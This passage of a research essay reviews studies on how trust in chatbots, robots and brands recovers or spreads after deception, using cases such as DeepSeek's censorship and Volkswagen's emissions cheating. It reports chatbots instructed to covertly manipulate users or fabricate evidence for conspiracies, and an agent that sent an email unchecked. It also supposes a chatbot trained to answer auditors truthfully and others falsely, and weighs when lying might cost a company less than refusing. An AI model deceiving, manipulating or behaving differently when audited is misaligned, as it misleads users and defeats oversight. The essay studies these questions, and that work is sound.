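The lies worked at first, and the second message got many people to pass even after one betrayal. In round 3, just after the second betrayal, the two groups trusted their partner equally little. The extra damage from lying appeared only later, when the partner behaved well. People whose partner had merely been selfish began to trust again, while people whose partner had lied recovered much more slowly.

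Before round 3, some participants also received a promise that the partner would return $9 every time. The promise raised the share passing money in that round by 58 percentage points among participants who had not heard a lie, but by only about 7 among those who had. An apology made no clear difference in either group, but it was general ("I really screwed up") and did not mention the lies. Schweitzer and colleagues accept that a more specific apology might have worked.

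They conclude that trust damaged by deception never fully recovers, but their data can't establish this. The long-run figures, about 52 percent passing after deception and 89 percent without it, are projections from four rounds of honest behavior, and the difference has a standard error of 17 points. Trust in chatbots could also recover less than the study suggests, because participants saw their partner's good behavior whether or not they passed the money, whereas someone who deletes an app never sees its later, truthful answers.

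### Robots and chatbots that people catch

People might judge machines differently, since it is unclear whether a machine has a character to reveal. They do seem to separate a robot's morals from its skill. *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023) describes a Danish experiment in which a hidden operator controlled a humanoid robot. After the robot violated participants' trust, their trust in its morals was significantly lower (p = 0.003), while their trust in its performance did not change significantly (p = 0.07). The second result is too close to the usual 0.05 cutoff to show that trust in performance was unaffected.

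A robot's dishonesty and its errors can be compared fairly only if they do equal harm. *Moral-Trust Violation vs Performance-Trust Violation by a Robot* (Rezaei Khavas, Perkins and colleagues, 2021) proposed such a comparison for a search and rescue task, with two failures of the same size, only one of which was a moral violation.

Attempts to repair trust in robots have had mixed results, according to *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023). Research summarized in *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) found that an apology in which the robot takes the blame can restore more trust than a denial, which is sometimes worse than no response at all. This differs from the accountant's case, but the robots' failures included faulty reasoning as well as behavior people might call dishonest. Promises are risky because trust drops more sharply when a robot breaks one than after simpler attempts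 at repair. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes experiments by Esterwood and Robert in which no apology, denial, promise or explanation fully restored trust in a robot that failed repeatedly.

When a chatbot makes an honest error, its credibility depends on who corrects it. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) reports an experiment in which 120 people got inaccurate information from a social chatbot, the kind that makes small talk. They then saw a correction from the same chatbot, from an expert chatbot or on a web page. All three corrections reduced belief in the false information equally. The chatbot lost credibility when the correction came from elsewhere, but not when it corrected itself. Self-correction could work less well after a lie, because people would wonder why the chatbot had not told the truth the first time.

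*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on a chatbot that people catch deceiving them. In the experiment, 488 Americans asked a chatbot for advice on a topic such as managing money. The researchers had instructed it to steer people towards a harmful aim, such as risky investments, and to hide this. About half of the participants saw labels beside the chatbot's messages that named its manipulative tactics, while the others saw an ordinary chat window. At the end, the researchers told everyone the chatbot's hidden aim.

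People who didn't see the labels moved 15 points on a 100-point scale towards the belief the chatbot was promoting, compared with 3 points for people who did. The labels lowered ratings of the chatbot's ethics (d = 0.85) and reliability (d = 0.78) more than ratings of its capability (d = 0.52), as one would expect after an integrity violation. They reduced people's intention to act on the advice no more than they reduced the capability rating.

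Even after the full disclosure, many people were still somewhat inclined to follow the advice. Among those who had seen no labels, the average intention to act on at least some of it fell only from 4.24 to 3.63 on a 7-point scale. Those who had seen the labels ended at 2.81, although both groups knew the chatbot's aim by then. Learning of a deception while it is happening seems to reduce people's willingness to follow the advice more than learning of it afterwards, when they have already taken the advice in.

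Smith and colleagues also asked about AI assistants in general, before the conversation and again after the disclosure.

| Statement about AI assistants (7-point agreement) | Without labels | With labels |
|---|---|---|
| They give useful, competent advice | 5.26 to 5.04 | 5.22 to 4.84 |
| They have their users' best interests in mind | 4.60 to 4.54 | 4.61 to 4.18 |
| They are honest about what they are trying to do | 5.03 to 4.52 | 4.83 to 4.26 |
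| I would act on their advice without double-checking | 3.29 to 2.99 | 3.47 to 3.07 |

All of these falls are statistically significant except the 0.06-point fall for best interests in the group without labels. Belief in AI assistants' honesty fell by about half a point in both groups, more than belief in their competence. So one manipulative chatbot produced some distrust of AI assistants in general, mostly of their motives.

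The size of the effect is uncertain. Nobody in the experiment talked to an honest chatbot, so these ratings have no control group. Participants also gave their ratings within minutes of learning that they had been manipulated, and "AI assistants in general" includes the chatbot that manipulated them. The experiment also can't show whether an honest error would have reduced trust less, because nobody talked to a chatbot that was merely wrong.

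### Lies that nobody notices

Unnoticed deception does not reduce trust in this way, and can even increase it. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then discussed it with a chatbot that argued for or against it. In three of the experiments, the researchers allowed the chatbot to invent evidence.

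In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.6 points out of 100 when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 when it argued against it. Participants also rated the statement "I generally trust AI technologies like ChatGPT" on a 7-point scale before and after the conversation. Agreement rose by 0.52 points among people whose chatbot had promoted the theory and by 0.37 among people whose chatbot had argued against it, a small difference (0.09 standard deviations, p = 0.028). A second experiment, with the standard GPT-4o, found a gap of the same size that narrowly missed significance. The paper's wording of one pooled result implies that the chatbot arguing against conspiracies earned more trust, but this appears to be a slip, since it contradicts both the abstract and the discussion.

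The misleading chatbot's advantage may have come more from agreeing with participants than from lying. Participants had chosen theories they found partly believable, which the misleading chatbot promoted and the other disputed. They rated the misleading chatbot as more collaborative. They also rated the two as about equally unbiased, so they apparently did not notice that one was making things up.

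Checking individual claims would not always have helped participants. In the first experiment, about a quarter of the checkable claims the chatbot made for a conspiracy theory were clearly false. But belief in the theory still rose by 10.7 points in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. A chatbot can mislead people by selecting true facts, much as a censored chatbot can by leaving facts out.

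After the conversation, the researchers told everyone whose chatbot had promoted a theory that it might have used false information. GPT-4o then rebutted the false claims in a second conversation with these participants. Their belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. Costello and colleagues don't report measuring trust in AI after this step. Participants gave their trust ratings before they knew that the chatbot had misled them, so the experiments show that deception reduced trust little while it was undiscovered, but not how much trust would have fallen after discovery.

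In the second conversation, people who had just read that an AI may have fabricated evidence talked to another AI that rebutted the first, and their belief moved a long way in the direction it argued. This suggests that discovering the deception hadn't made them dismiss AI answers altogether. Some of the change probably came from the researchers' written warning, but the experiments can't show how much because no group received the warning alone. Still, a warning alone would more likely have returned people to their original belief than taken them below it.

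Other experiments also don't measure trust after people discover the deception. In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, a study of computer security advice, participants did three tasks with a chatbot that gave sound advice and then two with one that researchers had trained to give incorrect advice. The researchers revealed the switch only after the last question.

McVerry (2026), *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes a Penn State experiment in which Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar tested what happens when people can check an answer. They told 477 participants they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one question and got false information back, such as that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. People found even blatantly wrong information more credible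 when the chatbot was more conversational.

Liao and Sundar showed some participants a small icon warning that the chatbot's information might be incorrect. Others had a button for checking the information, which was optional for some and compulsory for the rest. A final group had neither. Trust in the chatbot fell only among people who clicked a button, and nearly half of those with a choice did so. People who choose to check may already be more suspicious, which may explain part of the difference. The compulsory button avoids that problem, but McVerry gives no separate result for it.

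These results agree with those of Jones and colleagues, whose participants kept following an assistant that was always wrong unless they saw the correct answers. Reliance tended to start high and fall only when participants saw evidence that the AI was inaccurate. In another experiment, participants followed AI advisers 83 percent of the time and human advisers 65 percent. Users who start with that much trust in an AI have little reason to check for lies.

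### Whether an open refusal costs less

Users notice every refusal but not every lie. Suppose that each refusal lowers a user's trust in a company by 2 points and each discovered lie lowers it by 20. Lying then loses less trust on average than refusing if users discover fewer than one lie in ten. If undiscovered lies also make the chatbot seem more helpful, as they seemed to in Costello and colleagues' experiments, lying could still be better for the company when users discover more than one in ten. Outside testing changes the calculation because one newspaper report can reveal the same lie to millions of users at once.

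The 2 and 20 are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real numbers. No published experiment appears to compare users who met an open refusal with users who got a false answer and later found out. The nearest evidence concerns people who decline to answer an accusation. Ferrin, Kim and colleagues (2007), in *Silence Speaks Volumes*, compared silence with apology and denial in two laboratory studies, using participants from two countries. They predicted that silence would be a poor response to accusations of either dishonesty or incompetence, and the results supported them. After an accusation of dishonesty, silence, like an apology, fails to dispel the suspicion of guilt. After an accusation of incompetence, silence, like a denial, gives no sign that the person will improve.

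That is a warning to a company that won't say whether it censors its chatbot, but it applies less well to the chatbot's own refusals. A user who asks about Tiananmen has not accused the chatbot of anything, and a refusal may look like caution, a technical limit or obedience to the law. It may also look like an attempt to hide something, especially if the chatbot answered the same question an hour earlier, as America.gov did. The stated reason probably matters a lot, and it may also matter whether the user can get the answer elsewhere.

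Costello and colleagues' fourth experiment includes a few real refusals. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 to promote conspiracy theories, it refused outright in 15.6 percent of conversations and argued against the theory in most of the others. The experiment divided participants about equally among four models and two instructions, so roughly 25 people received a refusal, too few to detect anything but a very large effect on trust. The model's refusals also depended on what people had asked it to discuss, so these 25 may have differed from the other participants.

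A proper test would randomly assign people who ask the same question to receive an open refusal, a false answer or an answer that silently omits the main fact. Some people in the last two groups would then learn the truth. Half of them would be told that the chatbot had made an honest error, and half that its developer had trained it to mislead. The researchers would need to ask about trust after that disclosure and again after people had seen several truthful answers, because the effect of lying on trust in Schweitzer and colleagues' game appeared only during the recovery.

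## Whether distrust stays with the topic the AI lied about

A user who catches DeepSeek lying about Tiananmen may still trust it to solve an equation. That could be sensible, since Qiu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 left things out of its answers on politics and history but not on technology or the environment. The user could also decide that a chatbot that lies about one subject can't be trusted on any.

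Researchers should find out whether distrust stays with the topic before they ask whether it spreads to other companies' chatbots. Distrust can spread to other companies and still be limited to one topic, as when a user starts to doubt every chatbot on Chinese politics and none on mathematics. A survey that asks only how much people trust ChatGPT would record this as a small general decline. No published experiment appears to have measured how much people trust a chatbot on other subjects after catching it lying about one. The closest experiments are about errors rather than lies.

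### How much an error on one task affects the next

Biswas and colleagues gave 240 Americans an AI assistant for spotting grammatical errors, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. Each participant did ten rounds of each task in random order, for 7,200 rounds in all. The researchers scripted the assistant to be right 30 percent of the time on grammar, 60 percent on travel and 90 percent on pictures. In each round, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer, then saw both the correct answer and the AI's. They then estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time. Participants revised their beliefs at about half the Bayesian rate.

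Participants who ended one task with an estimate 10 points higher began the next with an estimate about 3 points higher, or 4 in a simpler analysis. The paper treats any such carry-over as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict, because the same assistant did all three tasks, and someone who knows nothing else about it can reasonably take good work on one as a sign of good work on another.

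The figure of 3 to 4 points may also exaggerate how much one task influenced the next, because people who think well of AI will give high estimates at the end of one task and at the start of another even if the tasks don't affect each other. When the researchers compared each participant only with themselves, the carry-over shrank to 0.4 points per 10 and was no longer statistically significant. But each person changed tasks only twice, so this method is imprecise and tends to underestimate carry-over.

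The AI's actual accuracy is a better guide, because the random task order determined which task participants had just finished. Each additional 10 points of accuracy on the previous task raised their starting estimate on the next one by 0.9 points. Someone who had just finished the 90 percent task would start about 5 points higher than someone who had just finished the 30 percent task. Judging by how closely participants' choices followed their beliefs, those 5 points would raise the chance of letting the AI answer by only about 2 percentage points. Some of this effect may come from the tasks themselves, since the AI was always worst at grammar and best at pictures.

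Because users update their trust slowly, a few bad answers lower it less than they should. But if a user then changes the subject to mathematics and carries some distrust over, that distrust also takes longer to wear off as the chatbot answers correctly.

The experiment can't show whether distrust caused by a lie would have carried over more than distrust caused by these errors. People tend to treat dishonesty as a sign of character, which could make them doubt everything the chatbot tells them. But censorship covers a limited set of subjects, and a user who knows this has a reason to keep trusting the chatbot on the rest. The participants apparently had no comparable information about which tasks the AI would do badly, since people with the same opinion of its previous work began all three tasks with similar expectations.

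### When errors elsewhere reduce reliance, and when they don't

An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers measured what people did as well as what they believed. In *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024) asked 611 people to predict how much water two fictional crops needed, given the sunshine, temperature and wind. They told participants to ignore the temperature and watch the wind for one crop, which made that task fairly easy, but gave them no help with the other.

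Participants studied 20 of an AI system's past predictions for each crop and practiced for ten rounds with feedback. They then made ten predictions for money, each time choosing separately for each crop whether to use their own prediction or the AI's. For some participants, the AI was as accurate as possible on both crops. For others, it made systematic errors on one crop but was as accurate as possible on the other. The table shows how often people used the AI for a crop on which it was accurate.

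| Crop | AI's errors on the other crop | Used the AI when it was accurate on both (%) | Used the AI when it erred on the other crop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Large, half of the time | 46 | 35 |
| Easy | Moderate, every time | 52 | 41 |
| Hard | Large, half of the time | 78 | 73 (not significant) |
| Hard | Moderate, every time | 71 | 82 |

Errors on the hard crop made people use the AI less on the easy one, by 11 percentage points in both comparisons. Errors on the easy crop had no clear effect on use of the AI for the hard crop in one comparison, but increased it by 11 points in the other. Erlei and colleagues had not expected this increase, and it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. Even the participants who used the AI more on the hard crop rated it as less reliable and less trustworthy overall.

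A likely reason is that people could predict the easy crop fairly well themselves. Their predictions were off by 8 or 9 units on average, compared with 12 to 14 on the hard crop, so acting on their doubts would have hurt their accuracy more on the hard crop. Chatbot users may behave similarly. Someone who catches a chatbot lying about Tiananmen might stop asking it for recipes, which are easy to find elsewhere, but keep asking it for code they can't write themselves. A researcher looking only at usage figures might then conclude that they still trust it on programming, when they may only lack another source of help.

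The two tasks were also much more alike than politics and mathematics are, since both were about watering crops. Erlei and colleagues point out that some participants may have judged only how good the AI was at irrigation.

In *Mind the Gap!*, a follow-up that used a real language model, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2025) had 32 bilingual writers compose one charity advertisement in English and one in Spanish with an assistant that was weaker in Spanish. The 16 who began in Spanish used its text generator 10 times for their English advertisements, while the 16 who began in English used it 28 times. The paper attributes this difference to a poor experience in Spanish putting people off the English version. But the writers who began in English also used the generator more for Spanish. With groups this small, a few people in that group who liked using the generator could account for both differences.

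### Related questions and easy questions

Most errors probably don't affect people's opinion of a chatbot on unrelated subjects. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 judgments. In each, a person estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. In a pilot survey that paired questions at random, people usually left the estimate unchanged.

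Vafa and colleagues then trained a model to predict when people would revise their expectations of the AI. It predicted a revision after 46 percent of wrong answers and 32 percent of right ones. Both figures are probably higher than they would be in everyday use, because the researchers deliberately collected more of the question pairs that change people's minds. Still, the gap suggests that wrong answers change expectations about other questions more often than right ones do. In one example, an error in chemistry was likely to change people's expectations about a question on metabolism. An error on a very easy question could affect expectations about less closely related topics. If the AI got a basic question about color wrong, people were likely to revise their expectations about complex chemistry, but a right answer made little difference.

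Anyone with an encyclopedia can easily find out who Liu Xiaobo was. A user who gets a false answer from a chatbot and takes it for an honest error may conclude that the chatbot lacks basic knowledge, and then doubt it on harder subjects too. A user who recognizes the answer as censorship has no reason to think the chatbot is ignorant. A lie may therefore reduce trust more than a mistake would on the subject itself, but it could reduce trust less on unrelated subjects if the user knows why the chatbot lied.

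### People who trust one system for some purposes only

Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, found that trust in a single AI system varied a good deal from task to task. Twenty computer science students used OpenClaw, an AI agent that can read files, run commands and send email, and rated it on 5-point scales after each of five tasks.

| Task | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask before acting |
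|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which assignment file to submit | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students objected that the agent had sent the email without letting them check it first, though most thought the email was adequate or good. They were therefore objecting to something closer to a violation of integrity than of competence. However, it involved no deception, and at least one student acknowledged having told the agent to send the message.

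The students seem to have done the tasks in the order shown. If so, trust recovered as soon as they moved on to the internship offers, even though the agent had just overstepped. This is weak evidence that the distrust stays with the task. There was no comparison group without the email, so the later ratings might have been higher without it, and 20 people are too few to detect a carry-over as small as the one in the three-task experiment. Some wariness remained at the end, when 18 of the 20 students rated the agent as riskier than an ordinary chatbot.

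Pochampally and colleagues suggest that their results are compatible with those of Biswas and colleagues, because people may carry over a general sense of an AI system's competence while deciding separately for each task how much control to give it. This is plausible and fits the crop experiment, where general opinions and actual use moved in different directions. But the students never estimated the agent's accuracy, so we can't tell from their ratings whether beliefs about competence carried over.

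Chinese users who know about censorship are in a situation closer to that of people using a chatbot that lies. Chen Qu and Wilfred Yang Wang interviewed 20 regular AI users in Shanghai in early 2025 for *Which AI do you trust?*, published in Melbourne Asia Review. Seventeen preferred Chinese systems, but several used ChatGPT for particular purposes. A lawyer complained that Chinese AI seemed to have "a cultural or political filter". It gave him stock answers when he asked about the government's shortcomings, while ChatGPT gave specific criticisms, which made it seem more trustworthy to him. A student felt Chinese AI sometimes "hides things", which he called a kind of risk.

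Other interviewees split their use between DeepSeek and ChatGPT for reasons unrelated to honesty. A product manager used DeepSeek for daily work because he thought company data was safer there, and sometimes used ChatGPT for more creative tasks. A graduate student also preferred DeepSeek because it kept her data in China, but she turned to ChatGPT to complain about her university so that the Chinese government wouldn't find out. Qu and Wang therefore separate trust in how a company handles data from trust in how candid and complete its answers are, two things that a question about "trust in DeepSeek" would mix.

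The interviews show that people can know a chatbot is censored and still use it for other things. They can't show how common this is, because Qu and Wang recruited regular AI users, which would have excluded anyone who had given up on chatbots after a dishonest answer. The interviewees also live in a country where censorship is familiar. Someone elsewhere who discovers it for the first time may react more strongly.

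### Whether knowing the reason keeps distrust local

The participants in the experiments on errors never learned why the AI failed, but the lawyer in Shanghai thought he knew exactly why he was getting stock answers. This may explain much of the difference between the two kinds of evidence. If people know that a chatbot answered falsely about Tiananmen for a reason that applies only to politics, they have little reason to doubt its algebra. Similarly, if they know that a censorship law explains one company's lie, they have less reason to distrust companies abroad.

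*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) provides some indirect support. In two experiments, 3,208 Americans talked with a chatbot instructed to change their minds on a political subject, such as housing policy. Some first read a warning that chatbots can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate and may present information selectively. The warnings cut the chatbot's influence by about half. Afterward, trust in generative AI was only 0.83 points lower on a 100-point scale among people who had been warned than among the rest, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.35 points lower to 0.69 higher. Although the warnings were about language models in general, people became more careful in the conversation without losing much trust in AI overall.

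A warning is milder than finding out that one has been deceived. In Smith and colleagues' experiment, AI assistants' honesty ratings fell by the equivalent of 8 or 9 points out of 100, although the two figures are only roughly comparable. Orchinik and Rand also didn't compare people who knew the chatbot's motive with people who caught it misleading them but didn't know why. To test the explanation directly, researchers would have to show everyone the same false answer, vary the stated reason for it, and measure trust and reliance across topics more and less closely related to the lie.

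How far distrust spreads would probably depend on why the AI lied. If the reason was a law against discussing Tiananmen, the user has grounds to distrust the chatbot on Chinese politics and perhaps on modern history. If the user learns instead that the company will distort any answer when it profits from doing so, they should also be careful about product recommendations and medical advice. Mathematics would be among the last subjects affected, because the company seldom gains from a wrong answer and users can often check the result.

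## Whether one company's scandal reaches its rivals

Marketing researchers were studying whether distrust spreads from one company to another long before chatbots existed. A company needs to know whether a competitor's scandal will drive its own customers away or bring it new ones. Most of the scandals researchers have studied involved defective cars or contaminated food, which are closer to honest errors than to lies. The main exception is the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the company deliberately deceived regulators and buyers.

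### Typical brands and typical faults

Roehm and Tybout (2006), in *When Will a Brand Scandal Spillover and How Should Competitors Respond?*, ran three experiments on when a scandal at one brand lowers people's opinion of the whole product category and of competing brands. The damage spread only when the brand was typical of its category and the fault involved something people associate with the category as a whole. Contaminated beef at a famous burger chain would meet both conditions. If the same chain had underpaid its cleaners, people would have much less reason to worry about burgers elsewhere.

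Arway (2019) explains the theory behind these experiments in *Rival Brands' Response Strategies to Mitigate the Negative Spillover Effects*, a master's thesis that builds on them. A scandal affects a rival only if people think of the rival when they hear the news (the rival is "accessible") and see the news as evidence about the rival (the scandal is "diagnostic"). The Bayesian example covered only the second condition. A perfect reasoner would reconsider every company the news was relevant to, but someone who reads about DeepSeek may never think of Kimi, and may keep trusting it for that reason alone.

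Arway describes one of the experiments as examining how a pollution scandal at Nike affected Reebok. Participants who were prompted to think about how the two companies differed thought Reebok less likely to be involved in such a scandal. So how similar companies seem can depend on what people have just been thinking about. A headline about "AI chatbots" lying could affect trust in ChatGPT differently from one about "a Chinese chatbot" lying, even if both stories describe the same answer about Tiananmen.

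Washington State University's *Food safety crises at smaller restaurant chains can hurt giants* describes an experiment in which Seo and Jang gave 380 people invented news stories about an outbreak of food-borne illness at either a leading fast-food brand, such as McDonald's or Wendy's, or a smaller one, such as Carl's Jr. or Hardee's. Crises at the smaller chains could also hurt the leading ones, so Roehm and Tybout's first condition is not a strict rule.

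Seo thinks restaurants are especially vulnerable to a rival's scandal. Someone who hears bad news about one carmaker can easily buy from another, but diners become hesitant about restaurants in general, and they lose little by not eating out for a few days. Many chatbot users are in a similar position because they can go back to a search engine.

### Why a similar rival can lose or gain

Arway also cites research by Dahlén and Lange, who found that a brand's crisis hurt similar brands but could help dissimilar ones, a contrast effect. *When do unethical brand perceptions spill over to competitors?* similarly found that perceptions of unethical conduct, which is closer to lying than food contamination is, spilled over only to competitors that resembled the offender.

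But sometimes the most similar rivals gain. In 2015 an outbreak of E. coli hit the Seattle restaurants of Chipotle, an American chain of Mexican restaurants. *On the tip of the brain* used the outbreak as a natural experiment on the reputations of other restaurants in the region. Only Mexican restaurants close to a Chipotle saw their reputations improve when the outbreak was more prominent in people's minds. The paper connects this effect to failures caused by practices that set a company apart from its industry.

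Something similar happened to Uber in 2017. New York taxi drivers were striking to protest President Trump's immigration ban when Uber announced that it had switched off its higher peak-time prices at JFK airport. Many customers thought Uber was undermining the strike, so they deleted its app and switched to Lyft, which offers almost the same service and had condemned the ban.

People readily suspect a company that resembles one in a scandal, but they can also easily switch to it. The outcome probably depends on whether they think the rival has the same fault. Customers angry about Uber's announcement had no reason to hold it against Lyft, but diners who learn that the beef supply is contaminated have no reason to switch to another burger restaurant. Claude and Gemini are close substitutes for ChatGPT, so they could gain a lot from a scandal that seemed specific to OpenAI and lose a lot from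 one that seemed to result from how all chatbots work.

A scandal sometimes reaches only part of a category. Mackalski and Belisle's *Measuring the short-term spillover impact of a product recall* studied a 2003 recall of Land O'Lakes butter in the United States. The recall hurt other Land O'Lakes products and, briefly, private-label products, which stores sell under their own names. It didn't hurt competing brands. Shoppers may have wondered whether Land O'Lakes also made the stores' butter, although the result doesn't establish that. If they did, the AI counterpart would be a little-known company's product built on someone else's model. Users who can't tell whose model it is may distrust the product after a scandal at any large provider.

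### What car recalls did to other carmakers

Most of the experiments measured opinions just after people had read a story. Borah and Tellis (2016), in *Halo (Spillover) Effects in Social Media*, instead looked at what people wrote online and what they bought. They followed 48 car models from three Japanese brands (Toyota, Honda and Nissan) and one American brand (Chrysler) through a series of recalls.

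*Social media amplifies damage of product recalls to firms, rivals too* (University of Washington, 2015) describes how Borah and Tellis used software to classify the topic and tone of daily comments on more than 1,000 automotive sites over 18 months. They then used vector autoregression, which predicts each day's comments about one model from earlier comments about that model and others. If complaints about the Toyota Corolla improve the prediction of later complaints about the Honda Civic, compared with using earlier Civic complaints alone, the improvement counts as spillover.

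A recall of one Toyota model led to more negative comments about other Toyotas, including very different kinds of vehicle. It also led to more negative comments about Honda and Nissan, whose cars had no fault. But negative comments about Chrysler decreased, and its sales and market value rose at least temporarily. The effect also depended on a model's market position. Problems with a top seller like the Corolla hurt the less popular Nissan Sentra more than problems with the Sentra hurt the Corolla.

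Online comments after a rival's recall reduced an innocent carmaker's market value by an average of $7.3 million over six days, a tiny amount for companies worth tens of billions of dollars. The effect on sales was more substantial. The American Marketing Association's *Brands May Suffer Impact from Rivals' Bad Press* (2017) reports that a 1 percent increase in concerns about a rival model reduced sales revenue by about $3.8 million a month. Borah and Tellis estimate that online comments made the effect of recalls on sales about 4.5 times as large.

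These results have two weaknesses as evidence about country of origin. Chrysler was the only brand that wasn't Japanese, so its gain may have come from another difference, such as the kinds of vehicle it sold. Also, vector autoregression shows only that one series of comments helps to predict another, not that people's opinion of one car caused their opinion of the other. Comments about Toyota could predict comments about Honda because, for example, journalists who wrote about Toyota's recall went on to look for faults in Hondas.

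Research on how US consumers responded to moral failures by Japanese and German brands also suggests that nationality matters. A failure indirectly reduced people's intention to buy other brands from the offender's country and indirectly increased their intention to buy American brands. The car recalls showed the same pattern, but in both cases the customers and the brands that gained were American. People may have preferred a domestic company, and a third country's brands might not have gained.

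### The Volkswagen emissions scandal

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of equipping diesel cars with software that recognized official emissions tests. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during a test and weakened them on the road. Volkswagen had advertised these cars as clean. The case resembles deception by a chatbot more closely than an ordinary recall does, because the company intended to deceive and owners couldn't detect the deception by driving. An AI company could do something similar by training its chatbot to answer auditors truthfully and everyone else falsely.

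Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2023), in *Firms and Collective Reputation*, estimated how the emissions scandal affected German carmakers outside the Volkswagen group. Companies share a collective reputation when buyers think of them as a group. If one company cheats, the others lose customers too, and the company that cheated doesn't have to compensate them.

Bachmann and colleagues combined difference-in-differences with demand estimation. Difference-in-differences compares how two groups changed over the same period. If sales of the other German makes fell by 10 percent after a scandal while sales of similar makes from elsewhere rose by 5 percent, the estimated loss would be 15 percentage points. This assumes that sales of both groups would have changed by the same percentage without the scandal. In demand estimation, researchers use buyers' choices to infer how much money each feature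 of a car is worth to them. They can then express the damage to a make's reputation as the discount that would make its car as attractive as before.

That amount averaged $2,057 per vehicle, and the other German makers' annual sales were 34.6 percent lower than they would have been without the scandal. This is not a year-over-year drop, but it is still a very large effect on companies that weren't part of Volkswagen.

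The two figures together suggest that a modest change in opinion can have a large effect on behavior. $2,057 is about 4 percent of the price of a $50,000 car. Such a small loss of value can reduce sales by a third only if many buyers are nearly indifferent between a German car and another make. Switching between chatbots is even easier than switching between makes of car, so an AI company could lose many users after a slight loss of trust. For the same reason, a large fall in usage would not prove a large loss of trust.

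Something other than distrust might explain the lost sales. Buyers might have turned against diesel engines in general, in which case sales of diesels from other countries should have fallen too, and sales of German gasoline cars should not have. Something else may also have happened to German companies at about the same time, such as a change in exchange rates that affected their prices. A demand model can adjust for prices, but not for every event that coincides with a scandal.

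The comparison group may also be a problem, because some of Volkswagen's former customers presumably bought Japanese or American cars instead. That would have raised sales in a comparison group of such makes and made the German companies' losses look larger than they were. A demand model can allow for buyers switching between makes, which is a good reason not to rely on difference-in-differences alone. Some former Volkswagen customers must also have considered a BMW or a Mercedes, so the other German companies lost sales even though the scandal gave them a chance to win some.

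Buyers may also have suspected that the other German companies were cheating. That suspicion would still be spillover, but not necessarily a mistake. In 2020 Daimler, which made Mercedes-Benz cars, settled US government allegations that it had also cheated on emissions tests for its diesels.

The most important point for AI is probably that distrust spread among German carmakers even though no German law had told them to cheat. Buyers had to guess that the companies shared a culture, suppliers or methods. Chinese chatbots do share a set of censorship rules. If American car buyers turned away from BMW on weaker evidence, distrust of AI systems from the same country could be at least as strong.

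The study gives little information about distrust of carmakers in general. If the scandal had made people equally suspicious of every carmaker, comparing German makes with others would have canceled out that effect. To calculate a spillover ratio, researchers would also need to know how much less buyers valued Volkswagen's own cars. Volkswagen's lost sales would be a poor substitute, because the company stopped selling the affected diesels in the United States, so some sales were lost because the cars were unavailable.

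### What happens when a rival denies having the same fault

In Roehm and Tybout's experiments, a denial from an innocent company helped if a rival's scandal had already damaged people's opinion of that company. Otherwise, Arway quotes them as warning, "denial will boomerang if no spillover has occurred." The denial then made matters worse by giving people a reason to connect the company with the scandal when they never had before.

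Arway describes a case in which spillover had clearly occurred. In 2009, salmonella at the Peanut Corporation of America led to 714 reports of illness and nine deaths, and other companies recalled more than 3,900 products. Jars of peanut butter weren't part of the recall, but their sales fell anyway. Peter Pan, which had its own contamination problem in 2007, advertised and issued press releases about the changes it had made since then. Its sales fell 45 percent, while sales of Skippy, which kept quiet, fell 54 percent. The difference fits Roehm and Tybout's advice, but with only two brands to compare, it may have had other causes.

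In three later experiments, denials meant to shape how people understood the crisis ("sensegiving") reduced spillover more than denials that withheld information ("sensehiding"). The difference tended to be greater when the two brands were closely related. An AI company that wants to distance itself from a censored rival would therefore probably do better to explain who decides what its chatbot may say than to insist that its chatbot is honest.

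Even a good explanation is weak evidence, because a dishonest company could publish the same one. An outside audit, as in the Bayesian example, would be stronger evidence. An AI company could let outsiders ask its chatbot the censored questions and publish all the answers. An audit may still draw attention to a suspicion that few users had, so the timing advice applies to audits too.

A company's response to its own scandal can also affect its rivals. Borah and Tellis found that advertisements apologizing for a recall hurt both the recalled brand and its competitors. Borah's explanation is that such advertisements draw more attention to the crisis and make people think about it more. A prominent apology from one AI company could therefore lower trust in chatbots from companies that were not involved.

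### A lie by ChatGPT and a lie by DeepSeek

Roehm and Tybout's conditions lead to different predictions depending on who lied. ChatGPT is the best-known chatbot and the first example many people think of, while DeepSeek is a prominent Chinese one. The table assumes the users are American.

| | ChatGPT lies to increase OpenAI's profits | DeepSeek lies about Chinese politics |
|---|---|---|
| Category the offender is typical of | AI chatbots | Chinese AI chatbots |
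| Others likely to have the same fault | Companies that make money in the same way | Companies under the same censorship rules |
| Rivals most likely to lose trust | Other commercial chatbots, such as Gemini | Other Chinese chatbots, such as Kimi |
| Rivals most likely to gain | Any that users think have different motives | American chatbots |

Whether distrust of ChatGPT would spread to its rivals depends heavily on the reason for the lie. If an executive had ordered the lie to hide an embarrassing fact about OpenAI, the fault would be specific to OpenAI, and Gemini might gain users as Lyft did. If OpenAI had found that flattering falsehoods keep people subscribing, users would have reason to suspect every AI company that sells subscriptions.

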